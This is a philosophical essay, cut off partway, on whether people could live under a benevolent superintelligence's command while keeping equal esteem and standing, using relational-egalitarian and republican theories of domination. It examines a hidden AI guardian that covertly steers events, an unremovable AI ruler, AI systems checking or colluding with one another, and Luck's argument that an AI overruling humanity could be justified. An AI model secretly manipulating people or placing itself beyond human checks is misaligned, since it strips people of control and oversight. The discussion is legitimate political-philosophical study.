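# Command, Esteem and Moral Standing Between Humans and a Benevolent Superintelligence

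## Power, authority, esteem and moral standing as separate hierarchies

Relational egalitarianism is the view in political philosophy that equality is about people relating as equals, not about equal shares of goods. Its defenders object to slavery, caste and aristocracy mainly because they set some people above others, and only secondarily because the people on top own more. They therefore have to explain what being "above" someone means, and most have concluded that it means several things. One person can rank above another by having power over them, by giving orders that they follow, by being more admired, or by having interests that everyone else gives more weight.

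A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human in almost every field, might direct human affairs well if it reliably aimed at human good. Could people live under its command without anyone esteeming them less, and without their interests and views counting for less? That depends on whether command, esteem and moral standing can be separated. The philosophers who distinguished them were thinking about human superiors such as husbands, bosses and lords.

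### Equality as a relation

Many egalitarian philosophers argue about what a just society should distribute equally, such as income or opportunities for welfare. Relational egalitarians focus instead on how people stand toward one another. Fourie, Schuppert and Wallimann-Helmer (2015), in *The Nature and Distinctiveness of Social Equality*, find this concern already in Rousseau, Mary Wollstonecraft and Thomas Paine, who attacked the ranks that birth and sex conferred. Some of their everyday examples are small, such as addressing everybody as "Mr" or "Ms" whatever their rank or education. They also borrow Derek Parfit's thought experiment of a world divided into two parts that have no contact with each other. One part may be much richer, but a relational egalitarian has nothing to object to, because nobody in either part gives orders to anybody in the other or looks down on them.

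Wilson (2024), reviewing *The Pecking Order*, dates the present debate to "What Is the Point of Equality?", a 1999 article by Elizabeth Anderson of the University of Michigan. Anderson defends the relational view by appealing to what egalitarian movements have actually demanded. In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, her 2016 essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), she points out that segregated schools would have been unequal even with equal funding, and that many gay activists rejected civil partnership even where it carried the same legal rights as marriage. Dividing goods equally would not have resolved either complaint. Ending discrimination is not always enough either. Women would still object to a boss who made sexual advances to every employee, man or woman, even though he discriminated against nobody. Egalitarians also do not object to every inequality. For example, no movement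 demands compensation for people born with an irritable temperament.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion from an invented case in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*. A boss may allocate up to four hours of overtime between two workers who both want it and are alike in every relevant way. Business reasons leave the choice open. If the boss gives out no overtime, neither worker has much of a complaint. If the boss gives one worker two hours and the other none, the second worker has a grievance, even though neither has less than they would with no overtime. Kolodny thinks that neither a lack of benefits nor a violation of body or property can explain this grievance. He explains it by a claim against inferiority, meaning a claim against standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. In a 2024 summary of his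 book *The Pecking Order*, he extends this explanation to corruption, discrimination and the demand for democracy, and describes the case for it as cumulative.

### Ways of ranking above

Anderson defines social hierarchy as durable inequality between groups, sustained by laws, norms and habits. She has divided it into the same three types for more than a decade, though her names for them have changed. In a 2012 handbook chapter, she called them command, esteem and standing, according to emptywheel's blog post on the chapter, *Freedom and Equality* (2019). In her Tanner Lectures, *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), she used "authority" instead of "command". She used "power, status and standing" in the SSRC essay and "power, esteem and standing" in a later lecture, *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society* (2024).

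In a hierarchy of command, superiors dominate inferiors. They can order inferiors about or limit their options at will, and inferiors have no means of challenging them. Anderson calls such power arbitrary, meaning that its holders do not answer to the people under it. Most obviously, superiors can order inferiors to perform a service. But they can also restrict inferiors' liberty without wanting any service, and several superiors can do this jointly. Property owners, police officers and the people who run shelters each limit where a homeless person may sleep or wash, and the combined limits are crushing even if each is modest. Superiors may also simply be free to harm inferiors.

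A hierarchy of esteem consists of feelings and their expression. People exalt the higher group and hold the lower one in contempt, and superiors make inferiors show them honour, for example by bowing and scraping. Anderson draws on social psychology to distinguish kinds of contempt. People ridicule groups reputed to be incompetent, control them paternalistically and dismiss what their members say. Groups reputed to be cold or dirty attract distrust or disgust.

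Standing concerns whose interests count. Businesses serve rich customers more attentively than poor ones, and police officers excuse conduct by the rich that they would not excuse in others. In the SSRC essay, Anderson includes people's perspectives as well as their interests, so discounting women's testimony about rape is also a case of unequal standing. Older typologies had wealth as the third hierarchy. Anderson replaced it with standing because wealth is only one source of standing. Power is another, as Adam Smith saw when he noticed that people are eager to serve the powerful even without an order or any hope of reward.

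Anderson finds all three hierarchies, of command, esteem and moral standing, in Marx's picture of a capitalist leaving the labour market with a newly hired worker. The capitalist strides in front and the worker has to follow. The capitalist has an air of importance, while the worker cringes. The capitalist will run the work entirely for profit, with no regard for the worker's interests.

Kolodny separates things that Anderson groups together. He imagines two people, Lowe and High. High may have more power over Lowe than Lowe has over High. Being able to withhold goods from Lowe or shape Lowe's surroundings is enough for this, even if High cannot hurt Lowe. High may also have more de facto authority, which is an ability to issue commands, as opposed to advice, that people generally follow. These commands need not give anybody a moral reason to obey, so whether the authority is legitimate is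 a separate question. Or High may enjoy more regard, Kolodny's word for favourable responses from other members of society, such as respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve one's interests. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes authority in this scheme as power that habit has made routine, and regard as "status power".

Power and authority are easy to confuse because they often go together, but a person can have one without the other. Someone who controls a village's only well has power over the villagers even if she has never told anyone to do anything. An elder whose rulings everyone follows out of habit has authority even if he can't punish people who stop.

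In his replies to critics, *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny also distinguishes having greater power *over* a person from having greater power *in comparison with* that person. Someone has greater comparative power when they have more power than the other person over the rest of their group. His example is a society without taxis, where drivers sometimes give lifts to hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never to black ones. A white hitchhiker has no power over a black hitchhiker standing next to him, but he can get lifts from passing drivers that the other cannot. The extreme of power over a person is bondage, in which a slave has a particular master. Caste is the extreme of comparative power, since a person may have no master and still have every member of the higher caste as a superior.

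Regard can differ even where power is equal. Suppose a state announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on whites than for assaults on blacks, but the two punishments happen to deter equally well. Kolodny argues that neither group has gained any power, but the state has clearly treated them as unequal in status.

None of these asymmetries is always objectionable, because what Kolodny calls tempering factors, such as how easy a relation is to leave, can weaken or remove the objection. He also limits the scheme to relations between individual natural persons, and a machine is not a natural person.

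### What the rankings have in common

In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) asks why Kolodny's list includes these items and no others. Being under someone's power and receiving less regard than other people seem like different ills, and Sharp sees no explanation of why one basic complaint should cover both. Han van Wietmarschen had already offered a unifying account in 2021.

Van Wietmarschen's *What is social hierarchy?* (2021) defines hierarchy in two parts. The first is a set of social norms. Following Cristina Bicchieri, he defines a norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most others in their group follow it and believe they ought to. Norms can govern feelings as well as conduct. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, Elizabeth Bennet is supposed to feel honoured by Lady Catherine's invitations as well as accept them. Norms alone don't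 create a hierarchy, since the members of a team can have different duties and still be equals. The second part is therefore a condition for ranking positions. Position A is above position B if and only if people who do and feel what the norms require *thereby* value the occupants of A more than the occupants of B.

Valuing someone more, in this sense, does not require believing that they are more valuable. A courtier who acts as if he admires a duke but privately thinks him a fool still values the duke more, because he treats him in a way that would suit a more valuable person. Private affection does not change the ranking either. A surgeon may love her husband, a nurse, more than any of her colleagues, but surgeons still rank higher at the hospital as long as its norms have her overrule nurses and defer to fellow surgeons.

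The account has most trouble with obedience and force. Privates obey sergeants they may not admire at all, so their obedience does not seem to involve valuing the sergeants. Van Wietmarschen answers that accepting someone's authority over what others do already means valuing that person more highly as a practical reasoner than the people who must obey. A medieval knight who burns the farms of another lord's peasants has overwhelming power over them, but they owe him no deference, so van Wietmarschen concludes that there is no social hierarchy between them. This is hard to reconcile with Anderson's view that an unaccountable power to harm is a form of domination.

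Van Wietmarschen also objects to defining superior rank by any list of dimensions. In Louis Dumont's description of the Indian varna system, Brahmins have spiritual status and Kshatriyas have temporal power. If superiority on any one dimension were enough for superior rank, Brahmins would be both above and below Kshatriyas, which van Wietmarschen regards as an inconsistency. It is inconsistent only if there has to be a single overall ranking. Brahmins can rank higher in esteem and lower in power, and anyone who wants to know whether a group that loses command also loses esteem has to rank the two separately.

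Van Wietmarschen's unified theory also has a drawback. If accepting authority is itself a way of valuing its holder, then people who accept a ruler's commands by definition value the ruler more in at least one respect, and no observation could show otherwise. The theory leaves open whether anyone must also value the subjects less in some other respect, as persons or for what they are good at. This is because van Wietmarschen holds that people can be valuable in many different ways and that nobody has an overall rank across all the hierarchies they belong to.

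### How the typologies line up

Splitting Anderson's command along Kolodny's line, and keeping her esteem and standing, gives four rankings.

| Ranking | Anderson | Kolodny | van Wietmarschen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power**: the ability to decide what happens to others or which options they have, whether or not the holder uses it | Part of command | Power over someone, or greater power in comparison with them | A hierarchy only where shared norms require deference |
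| **Authority**: a settled practice in which one party gives directions and others follow them | Part of command | De facto authority | A way of valuing someone more, as a practical reasoner |
| **Esteem**: admiration for abilities, achievements or character | Esteem ("status" in 2016) | Part of regard | Norms that require more admiration or praise for some people |
| **Standing**: how much a being's interests and views count when others decide what to do | Standing | Part of regard | Norms that require more care or attention for some people |

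These four categories don't exactly match Anderson's and Kolodny's. Anderson's "command" covers both power and authority, so her scheme has no separate place for the woman with the well, who has power but gives no orders, or for the elder, who gives orders but could not enforce them. Kolodny's "regard" covers both esteem and moral standing. Admiration belongs with esteem, willingness to serve someone's interests belongs with standing, and courtesy could go with either. Kolodny objects to disparities of regard that people have not merited, which allows for admiration that someone has earned.

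Anderson's hierarchy of esteem is also narrower than a difference in esteem. It is a lasting ranking of groups in which those at the bottom are held in contempt. A concertgoer can admire the violinist far more than the man in the next seat without despising that man. As emptywheel summarises her 2012 chapter, egalitarians ask that everyone receive a basic level of esteem and have equal access to higher levels, which is less than asking that everyone receive the same amount.

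The table has no row for moral status, which is what others owe a being for that being's own sake. People usually cite moral status as the reason for giving someone equal or unequal standing, but a person's standing can be very different from their moral status. For example, a landlord who ignores his tenants' interests lowers their standing without changing their moral status.

### Respect owed and respect earned

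"Respect" has so far appeared under both esteem and standing. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 article "Two Kinds of Respect" distinguishes two senses of the word. Recognition respect is a disposition to give a fact its proper weight in deciding what to do. Recognition respect for a person means letting the fact that she is a person limit how one may treat her. Everyone has a claim to it, including the cruel and the incompetent, and good conduct does not earn anyone a larger share. Appraisal respect is a favourable judgment of someone's character, or of the qualities they show in pursuing something. It comes in degrees, and people can lose it. A judge may have no appraisal respect for a swindler on trial and still owe him a fair hearing.

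Appraisal respect is close to esteem. Recognition respect is close to standing, but it concerns how much people ought to count, while standing is how much they count in practice.

Anderson draws a similar distinction in her reading of Rousseau, who thought that people have a deep need for respect, esteem and love. In the 2024 lecture, she writes that hierarchical societies tie respect to esteem, so the better someone meets the prevailing standards of esteem, the more standing and authority to make claims on others they get. Other societies weaken this link by letting some citizens win more admiration for their achievements while insisting on equal political power. Anderson thinks this makes it harder for unequal esteem to turn into a hierarchy.

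### When the rankings come apart

Anderson's example of someone who ranks high in one hierarchy and low in another is a rich man's wife under coverture, the common-law doctrine that absorbed a wife's legal personhood into her husband's. Anderson writes that a wife in early modern England could not own property, make contracts or go to court in her own name. Her husband had a right to all her wages, could control her movements and could beat her for disobedience, and divorce was very hard to get. Wives often won more freedom than the law allowed, mainly by contesting their husbands' authority and appealing to custom. But the law still subjected wives, including rich ones, almost completely to their husbands. A woman who had married into wealth could therefore enjoy high esteem relative to workers while being powerless in relation to her husband.

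This example shows that rank in one hierarchy does not determine rank in another, but it shows less about any single relationship. The workers look up to the wife and her husband commands her, but nothing in the example suggests that he esteems her as an equal or gives her interests the same weight as his own. Anderson is careful here, writing that the rankings can separate "particularly in relation to different groups". The question about a superintelligence concerns one relationship, between it and the people under it, so the more useful cases are those in which the same two parties rank one way in command and another way in esteem or moral standing.

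A person or group can rank higher in one hierarchy than in another. Brahmins and Kshatriyas are an example, if Dumont described them correctly. Kolodny mentions a learned slave, whom others might well think worth hearing but who would remain a social inferior in other respects. Anderson points to minorities such as the Jews of Germany before the Second World War and the ethnic Chinese of Indonesia, who had economic power and high standing in the market while the majority stigmatised them. A milder case is the newly rich, who can get attentive service in shops sooner than they can acquire the manners that the cultured rich admire. These cases don't show that separation is common, and Anderson thinks the same groups usually rank highest on every dimension.

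### One superintelligence in four arrangements

A benevolent superintelligence is assumed to be far more capable than people and to aim reliably at their good. These assumptions leave open its position among people in terms of power, authority, esteem and moral standing. An emergency in which a dangerous new virus has appeared in a city can illustrate all four.

As an adviser, the superintelligence works out what the city should do and publishes its advice with its reasons. The mayor may close the schools or keep them open. Residents can follow the advice, follow part of it or never read it. The adviser doesn't run hospitals or control supplies, and it does nothing to people who ignore it.

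A human legislature has appointed the superintelligence to administer quarantine and vaccine supply, under a statute that limits what it may order and for how long. It can close a school, for example, but a parent can challenge the closure before human judges. The legislature can also narrow or abolish the office, and the superintelligence then stops using the powers it has lost.

The hidden guardian gives no advice or orders. It notices the virus before anyone else does and prevents an outbreak by arranging for an infected traveller to miss a flight and for a laboratory to test the right sample on the right morning. It intervenes only to prevent disasters. The residents don't know the guardian exists, so they think they were lucky or don't think about it at all.

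Everybody knows about the open ruler, and its orders bind everybody, including the mayor and the judges. When it tells the city's residents to stay indoors for nine days, they do. No human institution can overrule or dismiss it. Its orders are good, and fewer people fall ill than under any plan human officials would have drawn up.

The superintelligence has the same ability and goodwill in every case. The cases differ in whether it gives orders, whether it can act without anyone's consent, whether people can remove it, and whether they know it is there. Real arrangements could fall in between. An adviser might be right so often that no mayor dared to ignore it. A legislature might keep the power to abolish an office, even though no one in the city knew how to do without it after thirty years.

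## The view that power alone makes humans inferior

The open ruler's orders are good for the city, but one old tradition in political thought holds that the residents have still lost something important. Philip Pettit of Princeton University recounts that the Romans thought a slave unfree because the slave depended on a master's will, however much latitude the master allowed. A kind master could make a slave's life more comfortable, but the slave was still unfree. Philosophers who build on this idea call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, and Pettit is the best known of them.

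### Pettit's account of domination

Pettit starts from a single choice. A traveller can choose to stay in the city, take the train or fly. Another agent interferes with her choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. For example, closing the airport removes the option of flying, a fine for flying replaces that option with a more expensive one, and a false announcement that the trains have stopped misrepresents the train option.

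An agent dominates someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will, even if it never does. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him say what he likes at election time. The worker can speak only because the employer is willing, so he has latitude but not liberty. Pettit, like Anderson, calls such unchecked power "arbitrary". Power can be arbitrary in this sense even if the agent who holds it is wise and generous and never uses it badly.

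Some choices are too trivial for domination over them to matter much. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties. These are the choices people need for a flourishing life in their own society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what contracts to enter. A superintelligence that controlled only the traffic lights could delay drivers at will without threatening any of these liberties, but one that could confine anyone to their home would threaten most of them.

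Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge how well the basic liberties have to be protected. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference that comes from the other's power to interfere. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a defiant slave who refuses to cringe is still unfree, while a timid citizen is free even if she cringes before a neighbour who can't interfere with her. Legal protection doesn't have to be perfect, since social norms or the prospect of being shunned may be enough to stop the rich from using some of their powers against the poor. These informal restraints would be much weaker against a superintelligence, which would lose little by being shunned unless it already cared what people thought of it.

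The test doesn't rule out looking up to people. Pettit allows that a free person may defer to someone whose affection or patronage she wants, and so may a patient who admires his surgeon's skill. So domination doesn't determine who esteems whom. It doesn't determine moral standing either, since a master may give a slave's interests as much weight as his own. But the master chooses that weight and can change it. People under an unchecked ruler might likewise count fully without having any control over how much they count.

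Pettit separates two worries about a powerful agent. The first is that it will probably interfere with people, and the second is that people are under its power at all. The superintelligence is supposed to be reliably benevolent, which removes most of the first worry but none of the second, since people are under its power however unlikely it is to interfere. Kolodny thinks the second is hardly a worry, and Pettit quotes him describing it as the complaint that there is "some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". Pettit answers that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. One is that some agent may one day acquire power over you, which is only a risk of domination. The other is that an agent can interfere with you now, which is a fact about the actual world.

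Other republicans give risk a larger role. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes republicanism as the theory that people are unfree if they are subject to a risk of arbitrary interference. If freedom depends on that risk, a ruler whose goodwill was practically certain would take away much less freedom than Pettit thinks. Frank Lovett and Pettit also give probability a role in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, their reply to the critic Thomas Simpson, but they want institutions to make non-domination itself as probable as possible, and having a master who will almost certainly be kind doesn't make it more probable.

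### Masters and pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be disastrous even if the computers were devoted to us. Like a pet with the run of the house, we would be free only as long as our owners allowed it. Sparrow thinks that most people who worry about superintelligence ask how to make it friendly and overlook the more basic problem of its power.

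Sparrow considers several ways a friendly machine might escape the charge, including by interfering only when this was in people's interests. He replies that such a machine would be a benevolent dictator, and that power used for people's good is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. He relies on Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, where interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. The friendly machine tracks them only because it wants to, so its interference is still arbitrary.

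Sparrow sees some merit in the suggestion that a superintelligence could ask people what they want and carry it out, as an executive serves a legislature. But he objects that rulers must be "hostage to reason", not merely listen to reasons. Citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop the government and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly. If they are right, it would consult people only because it chose to.

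The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that will never want to harm anyone. He admits that such a machine strains republican ideas about freedom, but he thinks people would still be unfree because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would also have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and would find it harder to make plans while wondering how their superior might react. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should ask whether to do AI research at all.

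One could resist this conclusion by denying that a machine can be a master. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no will. That may be right about a program that applies a tax rule, but it is much less plausible for a superintelligence that aims at human good and works out how to achieve it. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them, and a benevolent superintelligence would do this better than any person.

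Sparrow's argument about power is strong, provided that nobody could stop the machine, but it doesn't fully support the comparison with pets. Owners have power over their pets, but most also think a pet's life matters less than a person's, and they don't consult their pets about decisions such as moving house. This lower standing doesn't follow from the owners' power. A superintelligence could have just as much power over people while giving their interests full weight and asking for their opinions. Sparrow's prediction that people would pander to it also doesn't show that they would esteem it more, since courtiers can flatter a king they despise.

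### Luck's comparison with God

Not everyone objects to being a pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, cites Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Luck's own reply to Sparrow is more careful. In Luck's summary, Sparrow argues that we should want to be free, and that if so, we should not want anything to dominate us. Sparrow concludes that we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it would dominate us.

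Luck then puts God in the place of the machine. This God needs only as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly superintelligence, and may never have intervened in the world. Sparrow's reasons still apply. God would interfere only for good reasons, but people couldn't control that interference, depose God or look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow doubted whether a machine built to be incapable of hostile desires would be a genuine agent, but a perfectly good God can't have immoral desires either, and few people think that this makes God less of an agent. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist, and anyone who hopes that God does exist, believer or not, has to reject one of its premises.

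Luck rejects the first, arguing that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. Luck calls this optimal freedom, as opposed to maximal freedom, and supports it with two imagined futures. In both, humanity grows decadent on technology that a friendly superintelligence has helped it create, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though it is the only one in which the machine dominates people. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of the care and intimacy they need.

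Luck doesn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and says only that it might do so rightly. The two futures also support this less than they seem to. The machine in the second future protects the aliens from humans, and most people accept that someone may use force to stop a massacre. Power over people for *their own* good is much harder to justify, and the open ruler exercises that kind of power when it orders healthy adults to stay at home. Gheaus's argument would help here only if adults stood to the machine as children stand to parents, and Luck expressly declines to argue that they do. Even for children, Gheaus asks for the least dominating upbringing.

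The comparison with God also involves more than power. People who want God to exist usually expect to worship God, and they don't feel degraded by ranking below God in every respect. Their attitude may show that being inferior to the right kind of being is bearable, but it can't show that someone could be under such a being's command without also being inferior in esteem or standing, because believers don't try to separate the three.

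### Power that nobody uses

Kolodny agrees with republicans that slaves and subjects have a serious complaint, but he thinks republicans have misdescribed it. In his 2025 replies to critics, he calls concerns with domination "an unstable amalgam" of two worries, one about protection from invasion and one about social hierarchy. If he is right, a superintelligence that could be trusted never to invade anybody's body or property would remove the first worry, and any remaining unease would be about having a superior. Pettit disagrees. He argues that people under a despot will complain first that they are vulnerable to him, and only secondarily that they rank below him, as they do once everybody knows about his power.

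The two also disagree about what a well-meaning superior can do to remedy the problem. On Pettit's reading of *The Pecking Order*, greater power subordinates someone only if the parties also register the difference between them in one of three ways. The stronger party, whom Kolodny calls Hyman, may exercise his power. Or he may endorse it, for example by welcoming it, accepting gifts that the weaker party, Loman, brings to placate him, or wanting other people to think more highly of him because of it. Or Loman may submit, which includes fearing what Hyman could do, feeling grateful that Hyman uses his power kindly or not at all, and acting as if he had these feelings.

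Pettit infers that either party can end the subordination, Hyman by refusing to exercise or endorse his power, or Loman by refusing to submit. He illustrates this with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald has only goodwill toward Nora, and perhaps even regrets the power the law gives him over her, she is no longer subordinate to him. But she is still dominated, because the law has not changed. Pettit thinks this is a weakness in Kolodny's ideal, because it gives Nora a weaker case for demanding a new law. He also finds it odd that Loman could be to blame for his own subordination, since he might have ended it by being more defiant.

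If Pettit is right, restraint alone could not keep a superintelligence from dominating people. Restraint would not necessarily prevent subordination either, though his view implies that it could, because he says subordination can arise in any one of the three conditions. A superior who neither uses nor welcomes his power removes only the first two. Nora may still be grateful to Torvald for his forbearance, and by Kolodny's list her gratitude is a form of submission. Defiance alone is not enough either, since Loman can scoff at Hyman's orders while Hyman goes on enforcing them. Ending subordination would therefore take both parties. This is a particular problem for a benevolent superintelligence, because the better it treats people, the more reason they have to be grateful.

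Pettit may also have misread Kolodny. He notes that Kolodny doesn't comment on the possibility of undoing subordination, and several passages in Kolodny's book fit badly with that possibility. In one that Kolodny quotes in his replies, greater comparative power is enough to make Hyman a superior if nothing tempers it. Kolodny doesn't add that Hyman must use this power or be glad of it. The higher-caste superiors he describes would presumably include people who disapprove of caste. The tempering factors that Pettit lists from the book also don't include non-use. On this reading, Kolodny can allow that a hierarchy is objectionable even if nobody recognises it. Exercise, endorsement and submission would then reveal a hierarchy or make it worse, but subordination could exist without them.

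Some of what Kolodny writes also supports Pettit. Kolodny says that he cares about what happens in the actual world, not about what might have happened. He also writes that citizens can have equal influence because powerful people are disposed to respect it, which suggests that a superior's restraint can make a real difference. But his wording doesn't settle the matter, which requires a case in which the power is real but nobody is aware of it.

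### The hidden guardian

The guardian that secretly protects the city is such a case, and on Pettit's theory it dominates the residents. When it arranges for the infected traveller to miss her flight, it takes away one of her options, and it could do something similar to anyone in the city. It knows it has this power, as Pettit thinks a dominating agent must. The residents don't know, but Pettit holds that people can be dominated without being aware of it. Someone who learns only afterwards that another agent had this power over them will see that they were not fully free at the time. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people who have never heard of them, and unchecked power can similarly reduce the freedom of people who don't know it exists.

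The missed flight also shows what the residents lack. When the state makes a decision that some citizens dislike, such as building a prison near their homes, Pettit wants them to have good reason to regard it as tough luck, resulting from the proper working of a system they share in controlling and not from somebody's ill will. The traveller also thinks she had bad luck, but an agent she has never heard of, and has no share in controlling, decided what would happen to her and made it look like chance.

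It is harder to say whether the guardian subordinates anyone. Kolodny would object that it is not a natural person, but we can ask the question as if it were. The guardian meets the first of the three conditions because it exercises its power. Pettit adds that the weaker party must "presumably" notice this exercise of power, and the residents notice nothing. The guardian therefore subordinates nobody unless we drop Pettit's addition, in which case it subordinates at least the traveller.

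Suppose no virus ever comes, and the guardian watches for thirty years without acting. It takes no pleasure in its position. None of the three conditions holds, and on Pettit's reading there is no subordination. But the guardian's power over the city is permanent and inescapable. It intervenes only to prevent disasters, but it set that limit itself. If untempered power is what matters to Kolodny, the residents are as badly placed as they would be under any other permanent ruler.

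Suppose next that a journalist discovers the guardian and publishes the story. Some residents are frightened and others are grateful, and either feeling counts as submission. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, subordination begins on the day of publication, although the guardian has done nothing new. This implies that the guardian could have spared people an inferior position by hiding better, which is hard to believe. The residents would more naturally say they had learned that they had been inferior all along, and the theories on which the complaint is about power can explain why they would be right.

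Much does change on that day, however. While the guardian was hidden, nobody obeyed it, bowed to it or compared their abilities with its own. There was no hierarchy in van Wietmarschen's sense, since no shared norm required anyone to defer. The guardian had power over the residents but no authority, and it did not affect their esteem for themselves or one another. Their standing in its decisions was mixed. It gave weight to their interests but could not consider their views on how to be protected, because it never asked for them.

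Some republicans would not call even this domination. Gädeke (2019) argues for separating domination, which has a structural dimension, from merely opportunistic power. In a later passage that Kolodny quotes, she says that power resting purely on an agent's own resources does not express an asymmetry in status. A mugger who catches someone alone at night has such power, whereas a husband under coverture has structural power, because law and custom put him above his wife. The guardian resembles the mugger only in that its power comes from its own ability, not from a rank society has given it. But the mugger's advantage lasts a few minutes, while the guardian's would last as long as the guardian did. Because it would be so lasting, the guardian's power would determine what everyone in the city can do, even if the guardian had no title.

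### Giving the power up

If restraint leaves domination in place, a superintelligence that cared about human freedom would have a reason to get rid of its power. The easiest step would be to make a promise. For example, it might publish a charter stating that it will never override an elected legislature. Hamilton quotes Pettit's image of a doorkeeper, in which the doors must be open and there must also be no doorkeeper who can close them more or less without consequence. Even if the superintelligence made its promise sincerely, it could revoke it at will, so it would still be such a doorkeeper.

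On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, a promise might do more. Kolodny holds that officials do not rank above citizens if they meet certain conditions, such as using their office only for impersonal reasons and answering to citizens. Pettit points out that a constitution could force officials to meet these conditions, or officials could choose to meet them. If choosing is enough, a conscientious superintelligence could avoid ranking above humans by deciding to meet the conditions. Pettit himself accepts the conditions only when they are forced.

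A superintelligence could go beyond promising and alter itself so that it could no longer want to rule. Sparrow doubts that humans could impose such a limit, and he warns that fixed motives might also fix a mistaken idea of what is good for people. A superintelligence that imposed the limit on itself would avoid the first problem, but it might still fix a mistaken idea. It is also unclear whether the change would remove its power or only the wish to use it. Luck points out that a decent person may be unable to form the desire to torture a child for fun. That person is still physically able to do it. To lose the power as well, the superintelligence would have to give up its means of acting, such as its control of the hospitals, and be unable to take them back. A master who irrevocably frees a slave does lose power over that person, so a master's gift of freedom can be genuine. But a being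 far cleverer than anyone else might be able to recover almost anything it gave away.

Checks that humans hold look more promising, because they don't depend on the superintelligence's continued goodwill, provided humans can enforce them. The superintelligence that administers quarantine under a statute seems to be subject to several such checks, from the courts and the legislature. If the legislature abolished its office, it might stop using its powers because humans could make it stop, or because it chose to stop when it could have carried on. Humans have a real check only in the first case, since in the second they still depend on its goodwill. The legal text would be identical in both cases, and a city might live under it for decades without learning whether it could enforce the statute.

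If humans did hold an effective check on a superintelligence, they might become masters in turn. Simpson and Kolodny object to Pettit that any body strong enough to restrain the state is also strong enough to dominate the citizens, if only by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit replies that the people don't have to be a body that can make whatever plans it likes. They can be more like a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting a government out. For example, drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't enable them to attack cyclists together.

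This reply works much better for an electorate than for a committee. If nine officials held the only switch that could shut the superintelligence down, they could meet, deliberate and bargain, and they could threaten to use the switch unless the superintelligence did them favours. A large public with one fixed procedure for shutting it down, and none for giving it orders, would be closer to what Pettit has in mind. Even a team with fixed plans can dominate people if the plans leave it too much discretion, as in Pettit's example of lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim.

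Other AI systems might check a superintelligence where humans are too slow or too easily outwitted. Republicans have long favoured dividing a state's authority among centres of power that check one another, and a civilisation could similarly divide authority among several superintelligences. One might run the hospitals, another might review its orders, and a third might be able to cut off either. None could then interfere with people at will, as long as the others would stop it. But this protection depends on what each expects the others to do. Pettit describes a café full of hostile racists who dominate a customer because each knows that the others would back him up. Superintelligences that knew they would back one another would dominate people in the same way, even if they had never discussed it.

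AI systems that reliably checked one another might still leave people with no say, just as two lords who keep each other in check may both go on commanding the peasants. Luck quotes a definition by Samuel Arnold and John Harris on which power over someone is arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures give *that person* control over it. By this definition, checks between AI systems would prevent arbitrary power only if they carried out decisions that people had made, for instance by enforcing a court's ruling against a system that the judges could not have stopped themselves. People would then rely on the enforcing system and need some way to control it too. That might still be an improvement, since domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and someone who depends on several rivals has more freedom to act than someone who depends on one master.

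Any binding that worked would also limit the good a superintelligence could do. In Luck's second future, the machine can stop the war only because it has kept the power to overrule humanity. A superintelligence that had truly given up that power could warn people and argue with them, but it could not stop them if they went ahead anyway.

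## The view that an artificial ruler is no one's social superior

Promises, self-imposed limits and human checks would all work by reducing a superintelligence's power over people. Kolodny's theory suggests that people could live under all of that power and still have no superior, because a machine isn't the kind of thing that can rank above anyone. On this view, the open ruler could keep a city indoors for nine days without being any resident's superior. It would still dominate the residents on Pettit's account, because any agent with unchecked power over people dominates them.

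### Kolodny's conditions

Kolodny thinks one party is inferior to another only if three conditions hold. The two must have a genuine relationship, which Icardi (2025) explains in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* as interacting or belonging to the same society. One must be identifiable as higher and the other as lower. Both must also be individual natural persons.

The open ruler seems to meet the first two conditions. It talks to the people it governs, gives them orders and makes the final decisions, so only the restriction to natural persons could keep it from being their superior.

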